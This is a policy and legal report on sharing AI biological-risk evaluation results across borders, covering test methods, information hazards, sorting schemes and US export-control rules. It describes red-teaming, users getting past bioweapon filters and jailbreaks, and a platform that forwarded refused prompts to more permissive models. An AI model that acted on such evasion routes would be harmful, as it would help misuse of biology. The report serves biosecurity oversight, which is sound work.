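# Sharing information about AI and biological weapons risk across borders: what the law allows

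## What there is to share, who needs it, and which laws apply

Companies that build large AI models test how much those models could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The tests produce scores, recorded conversations with the model, experts' opinions and lists of weak points in the model's safeguards. This material is useful to organizations in other countries, such as a government institute testing a similar model, a company that makes DNA to order or a health ministry planning for outbreaks. Sending it to them may fall under export controls, secrecy rules, data protection law, confidentiality agreements or competition law, and most of those rules predate such tests.

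There are three kinds of information to share. *Capability information* covers how much a model could help with biological misuse. *Risk information* covers who might misuse a model, how, and whether anyone has tried. *Mitigation information* covers safeguards and their weaknesses. These safeguards include filters, training models to refuse, vetting users, and screening DNA orders. A single document can contain all three kinds. For example, if a user gets past a model's filter and receives a useful answer, the record of that conversation shows what the model can do, who tried to misuse it, and where the filter failed.

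### How a biological evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran one on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team got access on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions of the model on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model to the public four days later. Both organisations are American, but an evaluator abroad who had to wait a month for an export licence would have missed the entire testing period.

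SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model. One ran without classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Another, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards at all, and others had every safeguard the public would get. This let SecureBio test both what the model could do and whether the safeguards held. Without classifiers, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so the classifiers had been masking a weakness in the underlying model's own refusals.

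The simplest tests are sets of questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322, about working out why an experiment has failed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with an AI model's help got 28%, and the newest models of early 2026, working alone, got between 55% and 61%. Other sets measure refusals. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates, in tiers that run from the few topics SecureBio would restrict for everyone to ordinary biology that a model ought to explain. The same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, as SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out, so refusal scores should be reported with the date of the test.

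Evaluators also set longer tasks that use harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a task in which the model had to carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless substitutes. Evaluators may instead let specialists question the model freely, which is called red-teaming. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, did this with one company's chatbot and found that it volunteered steps he had not asked about. The company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

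### What the developer holds afterwards

**Question sets** come with answers and marking rules, and they often belong to the outside evaluator. A set stops being a useful test once a model has trained on it, and its answers may also teach human readers something. Question sets can also contain other people's secrets. One OpenAI test that Turner describes uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public.

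**Scores** are hard to interpret without the test settings, though they look like the easiest thing to share. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of OpenAI's main model for approved biology organisations, scored 78.3% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. OpenAI also calculated a score of 85.0% by counting every refusal as a correct answer, since refusal training may hide what a model knows. The company's indicative threshold for "High" capability is 80%, so whether the model passes it depends on how refusals are counted. On the same day, OpenAI corrected another model's score on a SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the first run had allowed web search and the comparison runs had not.

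**Transcripts** record everything the testers typed and everything the model replied, so other researchers can use them to answer new questions. SecureBio and RAND, an American think-tank, reread the transcripts of a laboratory trial described below and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*. A table of scores would not have shown this. Transcripts also contain any correct and dangerous advice the model gave, so they are the most awkward item to send.

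**Expert reports** assess the other information. The public may get an edited version, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of the February report. It called this outside review the first of its kind, according to another issue of Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*.

**Safeguard weaknesses** are mitigation information, and an attacker would want them more than anything else on this list. Anthropic disclosed one of its own in 2026, when it said it had run 133 million contractor conversations with its bioweapon filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in the search that followed, a model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming,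 and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

**Filter rules** determine which requests the software blocks. Another developer could copy them, and a hostile reader could use them to work out which requests get through.

**Records of suspicious users** are risk information. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had stopped five cases in which people used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. In one, a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with the model on work that Anthropic called clearly dual use, meaning that it could serve public health as well as harm. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the company shared findings with authorities and other AI companies "where appropriate", but did not publicly name the institutions, countries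 and techniques involved.

Governments also hold some of the risk information. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects that knowledge of how hostile groups and states seek these capabilities will stay classified, so only people with a security clearance can see it. A developer may therefore know what its model can do without knowing who is seeking those capabilities, while an intelligence service may know who is seeking them without knowing what the model can do.

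### Who abroad would use it

Other developers perhaps have the clearest need for this information. In one of Anthropic's five cases, users reached Claude through an intermediary platform that used American infrastructure to get around regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform passed it to other models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities. No single company can close that route. Developers could also test their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) that others have found, just as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

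Evaluators in other countries would need the question sets, the marking rules and the settings to run the same tests on other models. AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would check a developer's claims and advise ministers on them. The British institute is the best funded, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), but most of the models it has reason to worry about come from American companies.

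DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order and check orders for dangerous sequences. They would want to know whether AI models help customers disguise an order, so that they can adjust their screening, but they have little use for a model's exam results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, counts such screening among the main technical defences and says that easier data-sharing between the parties could help to identify threats.

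Health agencies would use capability information to decide which outbreaks to prepare for, and security agencies would use records of suspicious users to decide whether to open or close an investigation. Some of this sharing has begun. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money, to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic together promised the lab up to £200 million, mostly in credits for using their models, along with "trusted access" to those models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

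The work often crosses borders. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on a failed virology experiment is any good, and not all of them live in the same country as the developers. A user in one country may query a model in another and order DNA from a third. Even a meeting held in the United States can count as an export, because US law treats releasing controlled information to a foreign national there as a "deemed export".

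### How good the evidence is

Developers' safety reports are one reason to take the need for sharing seriously. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. By July 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as able to help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1, but as still below CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below the top.

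The companies made these judgements against thresholds they set themselves. "Treating" a model as capable is a precaution, which a company may take because it has failed to prove the model safe. OpenAI says its biology tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm. Nobody can tell from these reports how likely an attack is, or whether a person with a chatbot would complete the laboratory work.

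Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory part directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a stocked laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them.

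On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model that was not part of the original plan, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people modestly or helped them a lot.

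A null result from so few successes is weak evidence of no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were around 6%, and the trial's organisers explain in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing the result at that level. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They tested only novices, left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Developers have also released several generations of models since. The trial is still evidence against the idea that high test scores translate directly into laboratory success, at least for beginners with those models.

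Neither source establishes how large the danger is. Together they are still a decent argument for sharing information, because companies are choosing safeguards and governments are funding laboratories when each has only part of the evidence.

### Information hazards and the evidence gap

An information hazard is the harm that true information can do if it reaches the wrong reader. The size of the hazard depends on how detailed the information is and who reads it. An attacker learns very little from the statement "The model passed our threshold", but the transcript behind it might save him months. A hole in a filter is dangerous until it is repaired, and reporting it to the developer in confidence gets it repaired.

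This hazard also limits what researchers can find out. In Box 2.3 of their report, Bengio and colleagues explain why the biological and chemical risks of AI are hard to measure. Researchers who study how AI assists weapons development, or who publish the results, may unintentionally break national security law or breach the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans biological weapons. The legal risk is greatest for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Researchers therefore use "benign proxy tasks", which are similar but harmless, and have to guess how far the results apply to actual weapons development. Much of the other relevant data is classified, especially data on states' use of AI. Elsewhere in the report, they note that evaluators publish their results in varying detail, or withhold them because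 they are too sensitive.

Because little evidence is public, lawyers and officials find it hard to tell which results are dangerous. The cautious choice is to release nothing, which leaves the next person with just as little evidence. Publishing more widely would bring back the risk of misuse. Controlled sharing with chosen recipients avoids the worst of both problems, if the sender can answer the questions below.

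| Body of law | Question for the sender |
|---|---|
| US controls on civil items with military or weapons uses (Export Administration Regulations) | Does this information need a licence for this recipient? |
| US controls on military items (International Traffic in Arms Regulations) | Does any of it count as military technical data? |
| Export controls in Europe, the United Kingdom and China | Does another country's law also control this transfer? |
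| Biological weapons law | Could the transfer help anyone to make or obtain a weapon? |
| Security classification | Has a government restricted any of this to cleared people? |
| Data protection | Does it identify a living person? |
| Trade secrets and confidentiality | Does someone else have a right to keep part of it secret? |
| Competition law | Would it help rival companies to coordinate where they ought to compete? |
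| Reporting duties | Must the holder tell an authority? |

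## Sorting the information before anything is sent

What the law allows depends on exactly what the sender wants to send. A one-line warning about a test result can raise very different legal problems from the transcript of that test. The sender should therefore start by reducing each item to the least detailed version that still lets the recipient act.

Intelligence services already prepare shorter versions of highly secret reports, called "tearlines", that give partners the substance but leave out the sources and methods. Pistillo and Stix (2024) suggest in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that AI security institutes do the same with findings about models.

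The sender has to know what the recipient plans to do with an item before cutting it down. A health ministry deciding where to spend money may need only a warning, while a DNA synthesis company needs to know what kind of order its screening misses. If a request is vague, the sender should ask what the information is for before sending it, because the sender can add detail later but cannot take it back.

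### A ladder of detail

The least detailed message is a bare warning that a model has reached a worrying capability or that someone has found a way around a safeguard. The recipient can then test its own model sooner or ask for more information. An attacker who saw the warning would learn only that the route may be worth trying, a risk specialists call an attention hazard. But the recipient cannot check the warning or judge how serious it is, and after a few false alarms people may stop responding. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sets out what to disclose and to whom. It would let trusted contacts know that a model can be exploited, provided the message reveals neither the model nor the method.

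A score lets the recipient compare models with each other and with human experts, but it should come with details of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under this standard, each report should state the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, the number of runs and how people did on the same test. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a low score means the model is weak or the testers did not push it hard enough. Most of these details are harmless, so removing them makes the score much less useful and hardly any safer to share.

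The next level up is a safeguard fix, such as an updated filter or a new rule for screening orders. The recipient can protect its own system without learning how the original attack worked, so for other developers and DNA companies this level is probably the best trade-off between protection and disclosure. However, a fix made for one system may not suit another, and a recipient who has never seen the attack cannot easily tell whether the fix stops all of it.

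Another evaluator who knows the methods behind a test can rerun it and find mistakes. These methods include elicitation, which is the prompting, extra tools and additional training that testers use to bring out everything a model can do. The same techniques would interest anyone who wants to misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum found that many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was no consensus, so it reserved the details for trusted networks. It suggests that developers could still publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, so that readers can judge how hard the testers tried without learning the techniques.

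Full transcripts are at the top. They let the recipient check the marking and reuse the material, but they also pass on any dangerous advice they contain. The Forum has no separate tier for transcripts, but a transcript that shows how to exploit a particular model would fall into its most private tier. Only people who need the information to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency, would see it. They could share it more widely once the developer had fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months.

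A recipient may not need to hold the transcripts. It could send its question to the holder, who would search the transcripts and return the answer. Some health researchers already work with patient records this way. They send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them.

The less detail a developer shares, the harder the information is to verify. As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave the hazardous details out of its public report, give them to an independent third party such as an AI security institute, and publish that party's statement about them. A reader abroad then gets the score and some reason to believe it, if they trust the third party.

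### Three published sorting schemes

The ladder helps a sender choose how much to say, but not whom to tell. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) covers that second choice for the British and American institutes, formerly called AI safety institutes (AISIs). Thurnherr assumes that the information would be useful to the international network of such institutes, then asks whether it could include proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks.

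If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they keep it from the network for now, though they may still give it to a trusted ally. They decide less clear cases individually. Evaluation standards and testing software are shared by default. Detailed evaluation methods, risk forecasts, and test results for models already on the market need a decision each time. Pre-release test results, access to unreleased models, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies require high trust.

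Pistillo and Stix sort information by how dangerous the capability is. They start from a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and work backwards to the simpler skills a model must have before it can reach that level. In their example, a bank robber cannot open the vault without knowing about locks, and cannot pick a lock without steady hands. They group these precursor skills into zones by how close they are to the red line. Developers would tell an AI security institute about a precursor as soon as their own tests found it, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly the closer the skill was to the line, classifying it if necessary, and would alert other institutes that could protect it equally well.

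The idea is appealing because it gives people time to prepare. But it requires a map of the precursor abilities, and the one Pistillo and Stix provide is for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Somebody would have to draw one for biological weapons, and a detailed version would itself be sensitive because it would list, in order, the abilities an attacker needs.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) covers a different kind of information, newly created laboratory data about pathogens, and sorts it into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. Level 0 includes the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels range from data that could teach a model general patterns in viruses to data that could teach it how to make a pandemic virus worse than its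 natural form. Level 1 would require managed access, level 2 would require checks on the user's identity, and level 3 would require approval of each use. At level 4, users would also have to pass screening in advance.

Some evidence supports this scheme. When developers left data on certain viruses out of the training of two biological models, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary and acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect.

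### One report, three answers

Suppose a developer has tested an unreleased model and written a report on it. The report contains a headline result, a detailed account of the methods, and a transcript in which a tester gets past the filter. The developer has also attached some new virus data that it used to write the questions. This is roughly how each scheme would treat the package:

| Part of the report | Thurnherr's two tests | Pistillo and Stix's zones | Biosecurity Data Levels |
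|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result before release | Keep from the network; perhaps tell one ally | Tell the home institute at once, which alerts other secure institutes | Not covered |
| Headline result after release | Decide case by case | Not covered | Not covered |
| Detailed methods | Decide case by case | Protect according to the capability's distance from the red line | Not covered |
| Transcript showing a way past the filter | Keep from the network, since a leak could help attackers | Protect according to the capability's distance from the red line | Not covered |
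| New virus data | Keep from the network if proprietary or dangerous | Not covered | Assign a level from 0 to 4 |

The main disagreement is about the top row. Thurnherr worries that results leaked before release would help a company's competitors or a rival state, and that the company would then stop cooperating with the institute. Pistillo and Stix reply, in effect, that a warning on release day comes too late for anyone to prepare.

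How much this matters depends on how long a developer keeps a finished model before releasing it. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days before the public release, so an institute that waited for the release would have lost less than three weeks. It would lose much more time if a developer used a dangerous model internally for months. A warning without details, sent only to institutes that can keep it secure, would provide most of the benefit Pistillo and Stix want while revealing little of the information Thurnherr worries about.

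Only Bloomfield and colleagues have a detailed answer for the virus data. They wrote their scheme for data that trains models, so it doesn't help with the transcript, however dangerous the transcript is. A sender with a mixed package like this one should split it up and sort the parts separately, so that each part can carry its own handling label.

### The argument over sharing widely

The simplest objection to wide sharing is that every additional recipient is another possible source of leaks. Thurnherr points out that a leaked evaluation can do harm even if it contains no instructions, because it may direct a hostile group towards an approach the group had not considered promising. She adds that safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, since work that makes a system safer often makes it more reliable too.

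If an institute shares a company's secrets, the company may stop volunteering information, and many institutes have no power to require it. Pistillo and Stix also take seriously the worry that developers who learn of a rival's unreleased capabilities could rush and skimp on safety.

To solve both problems, they propose giving the information to an institute that does not compete with the companies and, in most countries, does not regulate them. A company should be more willing to talk to a body that cannot fine it. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it has enforcement powers, so they suggest separating the staff who receive the information from the staff who enforce the rules. On leaks, they point out that governments already exchange sensitive information about nuclear plants, banks and infectious diseases across borders.

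This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such exchange is impossible, but it does not show that every AI security institute could protect a transcript as well as a nuclear regulator protects its files. The reply to companies would also be weaker if an institute later gained regulatory powers, although Thurnherr notes that an institute able to compel disclosure would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

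Withholding information also causes problems. According to McCaslin and colleagues, developers' reports often omit basic information about methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether to trust a reassuring result. Thurnherr argues that institutes that share standards can avoid repeating each other's work and spare companies a different set of demands in every country. Thurnherr also sees some value in duplication, because several institutes checking the same result are more likely to notice an error.

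Developers have begun to exchange information among themselves. *FMF Information Sharing* reports that the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 covering vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. They have since shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. This is the industry's own account, and it gives outsiders little basis for assessing the exchange. In a later brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share voluntarily.

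Publishing information can simplify the legal position, because US export controls largely exclude published information. But publication is the widest form of sharing and cannot be undone, so a sender should not publish a dangerous detail just to avoid applying for a licence.

### How sorting goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to mark everything as dangerous. James Diggans of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience explained how this happens in a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Before publishing a report on weaknesses in DNA screening, Twist and Microsoft asked reviewers to assess it. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious had the most influence, because the usual way to satisfy everyone is to keep removing text until nobody objects. Nobody could settle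 the disagreement with an experiment, because that would have meant making the proteins and testing whether they worked as weapons.

Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models for protein design, had an easier time. His company told its reviewers to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly quickly. The two reviews dealt with different material, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. It is still easy to copy, and anyone who wants to restrict an item should have to name the harm, the likely reader and the sentence that would help that reader cause it. Marking too much as restricted keeps information from the people who would repair the weakness.

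A sender can also make the opposite mistake and treat a fix as harmless. Anyone who compares a filter before and after an update may be able to work out what used to get through, and the old version may still be running elsewhere. The screening project that Diggans described shows how to handle this. Microsoft's researchers had found that AI design tools could alter proteins of concern enough to get past the software that DNA companies use to check orders. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked on the problem confidentially with partners for 10 months and distributed patches before publishing anything. They still kept the sensitive data and code under tiered access at a non-profit, IBBIS, where a committee checks who is asking and why. Releasing the fix first lets the people who run the vulnerable systems install it before everyone else hears about it.

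The hardest failure to prevent is aggregation, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately become harmful together. The Forum's own tiers can cause this. For example, a developer might publish the names of the models it tested, as the Forum normally recommends, and later tell a trusted network that an unnamed model has a serious weakness. If the public report covered only one model, everyone in the network will know which one it is. The Forum allows developers to withhold a model's name when the results are dangerous, but that option is no use to a developer that published the name before finding the weakness.

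Leaving information out can also reveal it. Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and others might keep most of the details private when a model has crossed a threshold. If developers followed both practices, readers could tell from a suddenly thin report that the model was dangerous. Developers could avoid this by keeping the headings and length of their reports the same whatever the result, and always putting the sensitive details in a private annex.

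Aggregation is also a problem for pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their levels would need revising if models could learn dangerous skills from large amounts of low-level data. Their proposed safeguards include limits on how much a user can download and software that flags unusual combinations of datasets. Evaluation reports need similar safeguards. Before each release, the sender should check the new item against everything it has already published or sent, which requires a record of who received what. That record will not include what other developers have disclosed. An institute that receives reports from all developers could spot more of the dangerous combinations, but its files would then hold all the parts of those combinations in one place.

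## US export controls on biological information and test results

Once a sender has split a package into parts, it can check each part against the two sets of US export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civil items with military or weapons uses. The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items.

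Foreign organisations have to consider both US export controls and their own country's rules. In the version current in August 2026, *Part 734* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) says that the regulations cover all items in the United States and all items of US origin wherever they are. A British institute that holds a Californian developer's transcript must therefore check US law as well as UK law before passing it to a third country.

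The sender checks five things in order: whether the information is of a controlled kind, whether it is public enough to be exempt, which entry on the control list covers it, who will receive it, and whether the transfer needs a licence. The first two steps exclude most harmless information. A separate rule on Americans who help with weapons work can apply even to excluded information.

### Is it "technology" or "technical data"?

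Information that the State Department exclusively controls under the ITAR falls outside the EAR. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the ITAR cover biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, as well as "technical data" about those agents, meaning information required to design, develop, produce or operate them. Much of what a model can output about biology concerns natural organisms, so the ITAR probably affect only a small part of a typical test. But evaluators sometimes ask a model how to turn an agent into a weapon, and a good answer could be technical data.

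The equivalent term in the EAR is "technology". *Technology Definitions*, a copy of the text from DTSA, a Pentagon office, defines it as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, or refurbishing" of an item. The information can take any form, including a conversation. According to *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory in California, "development" covers every stage before serial production, such as design research, and "production" includes testing and quality assurance.

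The word "necessary" does a lot to narrow this definition. Information that does not meet it is outside the EAR altogether, as a note in Part 734 confirms. Nobody can grow a virus with the news that a model answered 60% of virology questions correctly. A transcript in which the model works out why a particular experiment failed, and how to fix it, is much closer to the definition. The ladder of detail in the previous section is therefore also a rough guide to the legal risk:

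| Item | Likely answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning or score | Not controlled | A description of the exact technical step the model solved |
| Test settings | Not controlled | Prompts that contain technical instructions |
| Safeguard fix | Usually not controlled | Filter rules that spell out the methods they block |
| Question set with answers | Possibly controlled | Answers that are all available in public sources |
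| Transcript with correct advice | Possibly controlled, more so as the detail increases | Advice that is general or already public |
| Unpublished data on a listed organism | Possibly controlled | A genuine plan to publish the data |

These answers are interpretations of the definitions, and a lawyer with the actual document might disagree. Transcripts full of wrong advice are especially hard to classify. Wrong instructions are not necessary for producing anything, but the sender would have to know that they are wrong, and might need laboratory tests to find out.

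A sender who is unsure can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. Neither settles whether the item falls under the EAR, so if the military rules might apply, the sender should ask the State Department for a formal decision on which rules govern. These requests take time, which is a problem during a three-week test.

### When a model produces the information

Neither definition depends on who or what wrote the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* therefore argues that a design for a controlled item is controlled whether it appears in a chat window or an engineer draws it. The argument follows the wording closely, and it matters for evaluators because a test can create controlled information that nobody gave to the model.

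The article also describes an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, a US organisation where two of the three lawyers behind the biosecurity article work. The Institute tested whether models already on the market would produce information that the ITAR control. It worked with an expert who had previously assessed for the State Department whether items fell under those rules. They asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

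The Institute has not disclosed the categories because doing so could help people get around the rules, so the experiment does not show that any model produced controlled biological information. The test items were not designed to check whether the models' answers were right, and the Institute describes the work as a proof of concept that did not measure how often the models gave such answers. The State Department did not rule on any of the answers. Still, the test is reasonable evidence that the problem is real for military technology in general, and a determined user could probably get more than the test's plain questions did.

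Biological evaluators have more reason to worry than ordinary users do, because they deliberately seek the most capable answer and keep a record of it. Companies also let their own staff use models before release, when the safeguards may be incomplete. If a foreign employee obtains a controlled answer from one of these models, the company may have broken the law without anyone sending a file. (Whether giving someone access to a model is itself an export is a question for the next section.)

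### Is the information public enough?

The EAR do not apply to published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, information counts as published when it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Making it available on an open website, at an open conference or in a public library is enough. A manuscript also counts when its author sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers and intends to make it public if they accept it. A researcher can therefore show a draft to a reviewer abroad without a licence if the whole draft is meant for publication.

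A second exclusion covers "fundamental research", meaning scientific research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. It applies only if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

Confidential test results usually count as neither published information nor fundamental research. A report that a developer sends to four institutes under a non-disclosure agreement is not available to the public, and the agreement restricts further sharing. If the developer can veto publication, the evaluator will also find it hard to show that the work is fundamental research. Research can still qualify if a sponsor checks a draft for its own proprietary information or for patent problems, or if researchers voluntarily submit their work to the US government and publish in line with its advice.

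Under a note to the fundamental research rule, any technology in a result becomes subject to the EAR once someone decides to keep the result restricted. Suppose a team writes a paper on weaknesses in DNA screening and removes a dangerous appendix, much as Microsoft's researchers withheld sensitive data and code from theirs. The paper remains free of the controls, but the appendix loses its exclusion because the team withheld it as a precaution. If the appendix contains technology, the team may need permission to show it to a foreign colleague who would fix the weakness.

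The ITAR's exclusion for information in the "public domain" is narrower than the EAR's exclusion for published information, because it depends on particular channels such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. Information on an open website may count as published under the EAR without qualifying for the ITAR exclusion.

A model's answer is public information if it repeats a textbook, but training on public sources doesn't make every answer public. A model can combine facts from many sources into a procedure that no source contains, and Just Security points out that an answer to one user is not a publication. This resembles the aggregation problem in the previous section. An evaluator can simplify the question by asking a specialist to trace each technical step in a transcript to a public source. If the specialist also finds the whole procedure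 in print, the exclusion probably applies.

### Which control entry covers it?

Information can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. The sender has to look it up on the Commerce Control List, which sorts items into numbered entries and gives the reasons for controlling each one. According to the online essay *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, entries 1C351 and 1C353 cover pathogens and genetic material from them, and 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing them. The pathogens come largely from lists kept by US health authorities and by the Australia Group, an informal group of 43 members that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons items. The entries change, so a sender should read the current list rather than a summary.

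Export controls give evaluators another reason to use harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. Instructions for working with an unlisted organism do not appear to be technology for a listed one. However, evaluators choose substitutes because the work is similar, and a technique may work equally well on both organisms, so using a substitute does not settle whether the instructions are controlled. A report that never mentions a listed organism is still probably easier to share.

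Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are classed as EAR99 and can often be exported without a licence. The main exception here is a set of "catch-all" controls, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in an article written under the Biden administration. Nobody may export a US-origin item without a licence if they know it will help to develop, produce or use a biological weapon. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, and the rule still applies to people who deliberately avoid finding out. BIS can also tell a particular sender that a transfer needs a licence because the recipient might use it for weapons. A sender should therefore look into any recipient who has no clear reason for wanting a transcript, even an unlisted one.

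### Who will receive it?

The deemed export rule, in § 734.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, treats "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. A person can release controlled technology in a conversation or by letting someone look at a screen that reveals it. Merely sharing an office with a foreign colleague is not a release, but explaining a controlled transcript to her, even informally, would be.

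An American evaluator in Washington who emails controlled results to a British colleague in California has made an export to the United Kingdom, even though the email never left the country. It would not be an export if the colleague were American. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* also exempt green card holders and people with protected status, such as refugees. All other foreign citizens are covered, including students, tourists and diplomats.

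The EAR and the ITAR treat people with more than one nationality differently. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes British and keeps his Indian citizenship. Under the EAR, giving him technology is an export to the United Kingdom, because only his most recent citizenship counts. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, the ITAR count every country of which someone is or ever was a citizen, plus any where he is now a permanent resident, so giving the same man military technical data would be an export to both India and the United Kingdom. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains the same difference to its staff. An employer that checks only an employee's latest passport may therefore miss a country that counts under the ITAR.

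The rules for a transfer can depend on the recipient's location and nationality. In an example from Just Security, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may trigger the deemed export rules, and the law may forbid it for a Russian in Russia. Employers cannot simply sort staff by nationality, because US employment law limits discrimination on that basis, as the section on personal data explains.

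Anyone who lawfully sends US technology to an institute abroad also has to plan for the institute's foreign staff. If a British institute shows the technology to an employee from a third country, the EAR may count this as a further export to that country. Part 734 offers several ways to avoid this. The simplest applies when the United States would have allowed the technology to go to the employee's country anyway. Another applies to regular employees whose only nationalities are on a list of close US partners, called Country Group A:5, if the release takes place in one of those countries or in the United States. For other regular employees, the institute needs procedures to prevent the technology from being diverted, plus a further safeguard. That safeguard can be a security clearance from the host government. Alternatively, the institute may screen the employee for ties to countries under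 US arms embargoes, obtain a non-disclosure agreement and keep records that BIS can inspect.

"Regular" generally means employed for at least a year, or working full-time at the institute under a long-term contract. Institutes often bring in specialists for short tests, but a specialist who visits for two weeks would not qualify.

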